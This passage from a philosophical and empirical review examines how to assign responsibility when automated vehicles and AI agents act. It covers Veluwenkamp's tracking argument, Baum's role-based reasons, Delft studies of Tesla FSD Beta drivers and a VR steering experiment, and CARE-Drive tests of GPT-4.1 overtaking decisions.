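The argument uses Thomas Nagel's distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. If someone has a reason to visit a woman because she is their mother, the reason is agent-relative, since it depends on who they are. If the reason is that the visit would produce a certain amount of happiness, it is agent-neutral, and anyone who could produce as much happiness would have an equally strong reason. Classical utilitarianism treats all moral reasons as agent-neutral. The argument has three premises:

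1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Tracking does an important part of that work.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot do it.

It follows that the account is incompatible with any moral theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

Veluwenkamp supports the first premise by separating whether anybody is responsible from whether we can tell who it is. Suppose a weapon counted as under meaningful human control whenever it minimised casualties. If it then killed someone unjustly, this definition would not help us find the person who should answer for the death.

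The second premise comes from the theory's supporters. *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2018) discusses convoys in which automated trucks follow a leader at intervals of about 0.3 seconds. The drivers behind can barely see past the truck in front and have too little time to react, so it seems unfair to hold them responsible for failing to avoid a sudden hazard. The paper links each driver's responsibility to how fully the truck responds to that driver's intentions. Veluwenkamp finds this idea attractive because it can connect a person to a machine's action without a direct causal link.

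A car braking for a lorry illustrates the third premise. If the danger is equally a reason for the driver, the designer and everybody else, the car's response doesn't single out any of them. This difficulty arises only if tracking concerns normative reasons, as Veluwenkamp believes, because motivating reasons are states of a particular person's mind.

The conclusion is conditional on all reasons being agent-neutral, which many philosophers deny, but the problem arises even if only some are. Veluwenkamp's example of an agent-neutral reason is the reason to drive carefully so as to avoid accidents. Someone who thinks that family ties and promises create agent-relative reasons may still accept that this one is agent-neutral. If so, tracking does not help in the cases where people most want to know who is responsible.

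Veluwenkamp offers supporters three ways to respond. They can deny that reasons are agent-neutral, which would conflict with many moral theories. They can return to motivating reasons, but then they lose the support of theories of individual responsibility, which concern normative reasons. The third option, which Veluwenkamp prefers, is to give up the second premise and use tracing alone to determine who is responsible. Tracking would then establish only whether the system responds to the right reasons and facts.

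This view fits the 2016 crash well. Poor tracking explains what was wrong with the car, and who should answer for the crash depends on what the driver and the people at Tesla understood. The view also gives a sensible result for John, whose car enforces a law. Lawmakers are not responsible for everything the car does merely because it follows their rule, since they would also have to satisfy tracing. The drawback is that a car could track every relevant reason and still leave a responsibility gap if nobody satisfied tracing.

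### Roles, and the extension to AI agents

Baum and colleagues try to keep the link between tracking and responsibility by arguing that people have many of their reasons because of the roles they occupy. For example, an AI agent might handle mail for the leader of a research group, who has a duty as a member of an institution to keep unpublished work confidential and a duty as a supervisor to mentor students. Even if confidentiality ultimately rests on reasons that everyone shares, it enters the AI's instructions through the leader's role. The reasons the AI tracks are therefore agent-relative "by construction".

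The same example shows why distal reasons matter for AI agents. Over a week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a good reason. Students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the declined meetings are theirs, and the leader ends up neglecting people a supervisor should help. Checking each refusal in advance would have defeated the purpose of having an agent.

Baum and colleagues propose that the leader write a "normative agenda" beforehand, setting out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, which considerations matter, and when it must ask a human. The leader then inspects patterns in the agent's behaviour, not just single actions, and revises the agenda. The leader must also answer for harms that the role required them to guard against, even ones they could not have foreseen, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Answering for a harm means explaining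 and justifying their conduct, and a good enough justification or excuse removes the blame.

Roles are less helpful with a car. The driver, the manufacturer and the lawmaker all have reason to prevent a crash, though their roles give them different duties. The driver should watch the road, the manufacturer should design for drivers who sometimes don't, and the lawmaker should set standards for both. But all three have reason to want the car to brake for a lorry, so whether it brakes doesn't show whose reasons it follows. Its behaviour can show this only when their reasons conflict, as when John wants to drive on and the law requires him to stop. When their reasons agree, the roles show what each party should have done, and tracking adds little.

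Baum and colleagues accept part of this limit. They say their reply covers only cases with an identifiable person in a role whose reasons the system tracks, and they leave systems with several such people to later work. They allow that more than one party may have to answer for the same harm. If the leader wrote a sensible agenda and the software failed to follow it, the software's provider must answer for the failure, and the leader must still answer for the harm. Neither party's responsibility reduces the other's. In the Florida crash, this would mean that McGee and Tesla each owed the victims a full account of what they had done, whatever share of the compensation each had to pay.

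## Attempts to measure whether cars respond to human reasons

People who argue about responsibility often assume that somebody can tell whether a car tracks human reasons. Engineers have tried to find ways to check this. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have done most of this work, so the evidence comes largely from one group of collaborators.

### From two conditions to four properties

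Tracking and tracing are too abstract to build or test directly. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, therefore proposed four properties that designers can work on, for any system in which people and AI act together:

1. The system has an explicit moral operating domain, and stays within it. Carmakers already specify the roads and conditions that their automation can handle. The moral domain adds the situations in which it ought to operate.
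2. People and automation have compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities. A car can become dangerous if the driver believes that the automation is in control while the automation treats the driver as in control.
3. People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A driver who may take the wheel at any time, but gets an alarm only at the last second, has authority without ability.
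4. The system's actions link to people who are aware of their moral responsibility. The link runs forward, in that people know they are responsible when they make a decision, and backward, in that others can later find the decisions that led to an outcome.

The first property supports both tracking and tracing, the second mainly tracking, and the fourth tracing. The third enables people to do what the others make them responsible for. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that the fourth may be stricter than the original theory, because it requires a record that others can inspect. They also expect the boundaries of a moral domain to remain imprecise, since people disagree about morality and much of it is hard to measure. Engineers can use the properties as a guide to what to look for, but the properties don't include a threshold that a system must meet.

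The proximity scale has also been used in design. In 2023, Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio published a paper on mixed traffic, where automated vehicles share the road with people. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) says the paper used the scale as a basis for guidelines on how people and automation should interact in such traffic. The guidelines gave designers advice but didn't provide a way to measure a particular car.

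### What drivers feel and what they do

Suryana and colleagues looked for signs of tracking in interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta. Of these interviews, 99 were good enough to analyse. They searched the transcripts for passages where a word about safety or trust appeared near a mention of accelerating, braking, changing lanes or keeping in lane. They then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted and how the driver felt about it.

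Across the four tasks, drivers described feeling unsafe in 37 passages, and in all of them the car had not done what the driver wanted. They described feeling safe in 54 passages, but the car had not done what the driver wanted in 13 of those either. The car had done what the driver wanted in 22 of the 24 passages that expressed trust, and in only one of the ten that expressed a lack of trust.

The 37 passages are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers took both judgments from the same remarks. A driver who complains that the car brakes too hard is both reporting a failure and explaining a fear. The 13 exceptions are more informative. Some drivers felt safe because they could easily take over, including one who almost always kept a foot on the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly. Others assumed the car knew better than they did. Feeling safe is therefore an unreliable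 sign of tracking. The study also covers only drivers' proximal reasons, such as how and when to brake, and leaves out their longer-term plans, other people's reasons and tracing.

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George and colleagues recorded what drivers did as well as what they felt. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets steered a car along a simulated rural road, overtaking slower traffic. The car held a steady 50 km/h, and they could not brake or accelerate. In every automated trial, the software failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered into the motorcycle's path without warning, so only the driver could prevent a crash.

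Each driver did four trials in each of two modes. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both turn the wheel continuously, and the driver feels the automation's pull. In traded control, the automation steers until the driver pushes hard enough, then stops steering completely. It gradually resumes once the driver has stopped pushing for more than a second. Traded control is closer to a dual-mode vehicle, where control passes back and forth.

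Four of the eight predictions about behaviour held. Under shared control, drivers reacted faster to the failures than under traded control (by 1.33 standard deviations), left more time before a possible collision, needed less peak force and intervened more often. The expected differences in steering conflict, steering reversals, smoothness and deviation from the automation's path did not appear. Some of the difference in reactions and interventions may come from how the researchers measured them. Under shared control they looked for the driver and the automation pushing against each other, while under traded control they looked for a transfer of control.

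After each trial, drivers rated statements on a scale from 1 to 10, including that they had sufficient control and that the vehicle understood their intentions. The statements covered parts of the second, third and fourth properties. The researchers left out the first property because both modes had the same operating domain.

Only one of the 15 predictions linking behaviour to these ratings held. The more a driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt understood (slope -0.34, p = 0.001). This result would remain significant after a standard correction for 15 tests. Contrary to another prediction, slower reactions went with a stronger sense of control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014), but this result would not remain significant after the same correction and may be due to chance.

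If the link between feeling in control and reacting late is real, complacency might explain it, since people who feel in control may relax. But shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings for control, which counts against that explanation. George and colleagues suggest instead that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which feels more like being in control. In that case, a design could get high ratings for control partly because its drivers react late.

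The one confirmed prediction is not evidence of tracking either. The automation followed a path the researchers had recorded beforehand, and its settings never adapted to the driver, so it would have aimed for the same path whatever the driver wanted. Drivers who felt understood happened to want roughly the recorded path, just as the tennis viewer's belief about Federer happened to be true. The car did yield to force on the wheel, so it responded to the most proximal reasons, as the Tesla in the 2016 crash would have.

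George and colleagues take this to mean that careful tuning may be enough to make drivers feel understood. But a manufacturer could also tune a car to feel responsive when it does not respond to its driver's plans.

Drivers felt highly responsible in both modes. The researchers had told them to intervene when the automation behaved unsafely, and this seems to have been enough to make them feel this way, even though the system's limits may have made intervening harder. The ratings therefore measure the awareness of responsibility that the fourth property requires, but not whether anyone could trace a crash back to earlier decisions. The experiment also did not test distal reasons, since the automation had no way to respond to a driver's wider plans. Lawmakers and other road users had no part in the assessment.

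The 24 participants were 23 to 36 years old and came from Delft's student and research community, and many had little experience of automated vehicles. A sample this small could easily have missed real relationships, so the failed predictions don't show that behaviour and perception are unrelated. Drivers also expected failures and met one in every trial, and trials lasted less than two minutes, so the study is a poor test of attention after weeks of uneventful driving, when people supervising Level 2 cars are most likely to stop watching. The traded control also had none of the alarms or takeover requests that a more advanced version could include. George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method, not as findings about drivers in general.

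### The reasons of people outside the car

Studying distal reasons takes other methods, because lawmakers and the public don't sit in the driver's seat. As a starting point, Suryana and colleagues sorted the answers from the 2025 interviews with 18 experts into 13 kinds of reasons, including safety, traffic law, fairness, efficiency, comfort, local custom and the driver's readiness to take over.

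Some experts cited safety as a reason for the car to stay behind the cyclist, while others cited it as a reason to overtake, because a very slow car disrupts the traffic around it. An instruction to drive safely therefore doesn't settle whether the car should overtake.

The interviews are also a weaker test of the proximity scale than they appear. The researchers used the scale's levels to guide their sorting of the answers, so they were bound to find reasons at those levels. The results show that people can use the scale to organise distal and proximal reasons, but not that it is the best way to do so. The interviews also did not test tracing or any car's behaviour.

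To compare a car's options, someone has to turn such reasons into numbers. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana and colleagues did this for three people affected by the cyclist scenario. The policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to avoid delay, and the cyclist wants enough space and doesn't want a car close behind for long. Each path the car might take gets a score between 0 and 1 from each person, averaged over the whole manoeuvre. The total score for a path T is

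S(T) = B(w) × [w₁F₁(T) + w₂F₂(T) + w₃F₃(T)]

where F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the three people's scores and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights they receive. B(w) is a penalty for unequal weights. It equals 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when somebody has no weight at all.

The simulation compared four paths: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind. With equal weights, overtaking with the small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Staying behind scored highest when the policymaker had much more weight, and overtaking with the large gap did when the cyclist had much more weight. Small changes in the weights could abruptly change which path scored highest, and the researchers do not say which weights are right.

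The penalty doesn't help with that choice. For any given set of weights, it multiplies the scores of all four paths by the same number, so it cannot change which path is chosen. At most, it can show a designer that the weights are lopsided.

The result also depends on how the researchers translated each reason into a formula. Their policymaker formula still gives a car one metre over the centreline a score of about 0.82, while a police officer might regard any crossing of a solid line as illegal. The researchers based the driver's and cyclist's formulas on earlier studies of impatience and discomfort, but they didn't ask drivers, cyclists or policymakers to judge the four paths. The method can therefore show whether a choice fits a stated set of reasons, including distal ones, but not whether the set is correct. A regulator could still use it to infer which weights might explain a car's choices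 without seeing the source code. The method doesn't test whether a car obeys its driver's immediate commands, or whether anyone satisfies tracing.

*CARE-Drive* instead gave vision-language models reasons in words. Suryana and colleagues showed three versions of GPT-4.1 an image of the road ahead, with speeds and distances in text, and asked whether the car should overtake the cyclist or stay behind. As in the experts' video, overtaking was illegal but the opposite lane was empty. The car had been following the cyclist for 24 seconds. Some prompts included a policy, built from the 13 kinds of reasons, that put avoiding physical harm first and had the model weigh the other reasons against each other. The table shows how many times each model chose to overtake in 30 runs.

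| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Reasons, with step-by-step reasoning | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Reasons, with separate reasoning about each option | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Without the reasons, no model overtook, even when prompted to reason first. The policy clearly changed the decisions, but the 13 kinds of reasons always appeared together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The policy may have worked mainly by allowing the models to weigh traffic law against other things.

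Agreement with experts is also weak support here. The researchers counted overtaking as the expert answer, but that answer came from interviews in which only some experts said what the car should do. The researchers then chose the model and prompt for the next stage partly because the resulting output agreed with that answer.

That next stage is closer to a test of tracking because it varied the circumstances. GPT-4.1 faced an oncoming car in 120 combinations of conditions, each run 30 times. Raising the time to collision from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds multiplied the odds of overtaking by about 20. A vehicle waiting behind multiplied them by 3.8, while a passenger in a hurry reduced them by 58%. The time already spent behind the cyclist made no significant difference.

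The researchers had expected a hurried passenger to make overtaking more likely, since people under time pressure take more risks. But that describes what motivates drivers, and being late may not be a good reason to cross a solid line in front of oncoming traffic. Still, it is hard to see why being late should count against overtaking.

A more serious problem was that the model's decisions varied with the length of its explanation, which is no reason to overtake or to stay behind and so should not have affected them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a thermometer, in which the mercury should move with the temperature but not with the humidity. Asking GPT-4.1 for a few sentences, instead of setting no limit, reduced the odds of overtaking by more than 98%. But when there was no oncoming car and nothing behind, the same limit raised the overtaking rate from 77% to 97%.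 With a vehicle behind and still no oncoming car, it cut the rate from 40% to 3%.

Answers with no length limit took about 17 to 20 seconds, and short ones took about 4 to 6. The model responded best to its circumstances without the limit, when it was too slow for most decisions in traffic. Newer models were already available and may do better, but the researchers left them out because of cost and limited access. CARE-Drive tests whether a model responds to distal reasons and to some features of the situation. It has no driver who can steer or override the decision, so it doesn't test proximal reasons or tracing.

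### Why tracing is harder to measure

*Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), a doctoral dissertation that draws on this research, concludes that recorded behaviour can capture some aspects of tracking, but that tracing can't be inferred from behaviour alone. Tracing depends partly on what people understand. Two drivers may brake at the same moment, one because they understand the car's limits and their own role, and the other because something startled them. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find out what they knew. Someone checking a manufacturer would likewise have to find out what its engineers knew and which decisions they made.

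The dissertation also describes meaningful human control as "an empirically observable property" when researchers combine people's perceptions with objective data. The simulator study combined the two but gives this claim only limited support. It confirmed one of 15 links, and that link involved a feeling that a controller with no grasp of the driver's intentions could produce. Suryana is more cautious in the propositions accompanying the dissertation, one of which is that nobody will ever hear a system described as fully under meaningful human control. This fits the 2020 paper, which treats tracking and tracing as matters of degree.

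Another proposition is that human operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. Some drivers' comments from the simulator are consistent with this. They reported feeling more responsible when they distrusted the automation or were overtaking, and less responsible on quiet, straight stretches. If the proposition is right, making a car smoother and safer will tend to weaken its driver's sense of responsibility. Making the car feel dangerous would be a bad remedy. The tracing condition offers another, because the person who satisfies it could work for the manufacturer.
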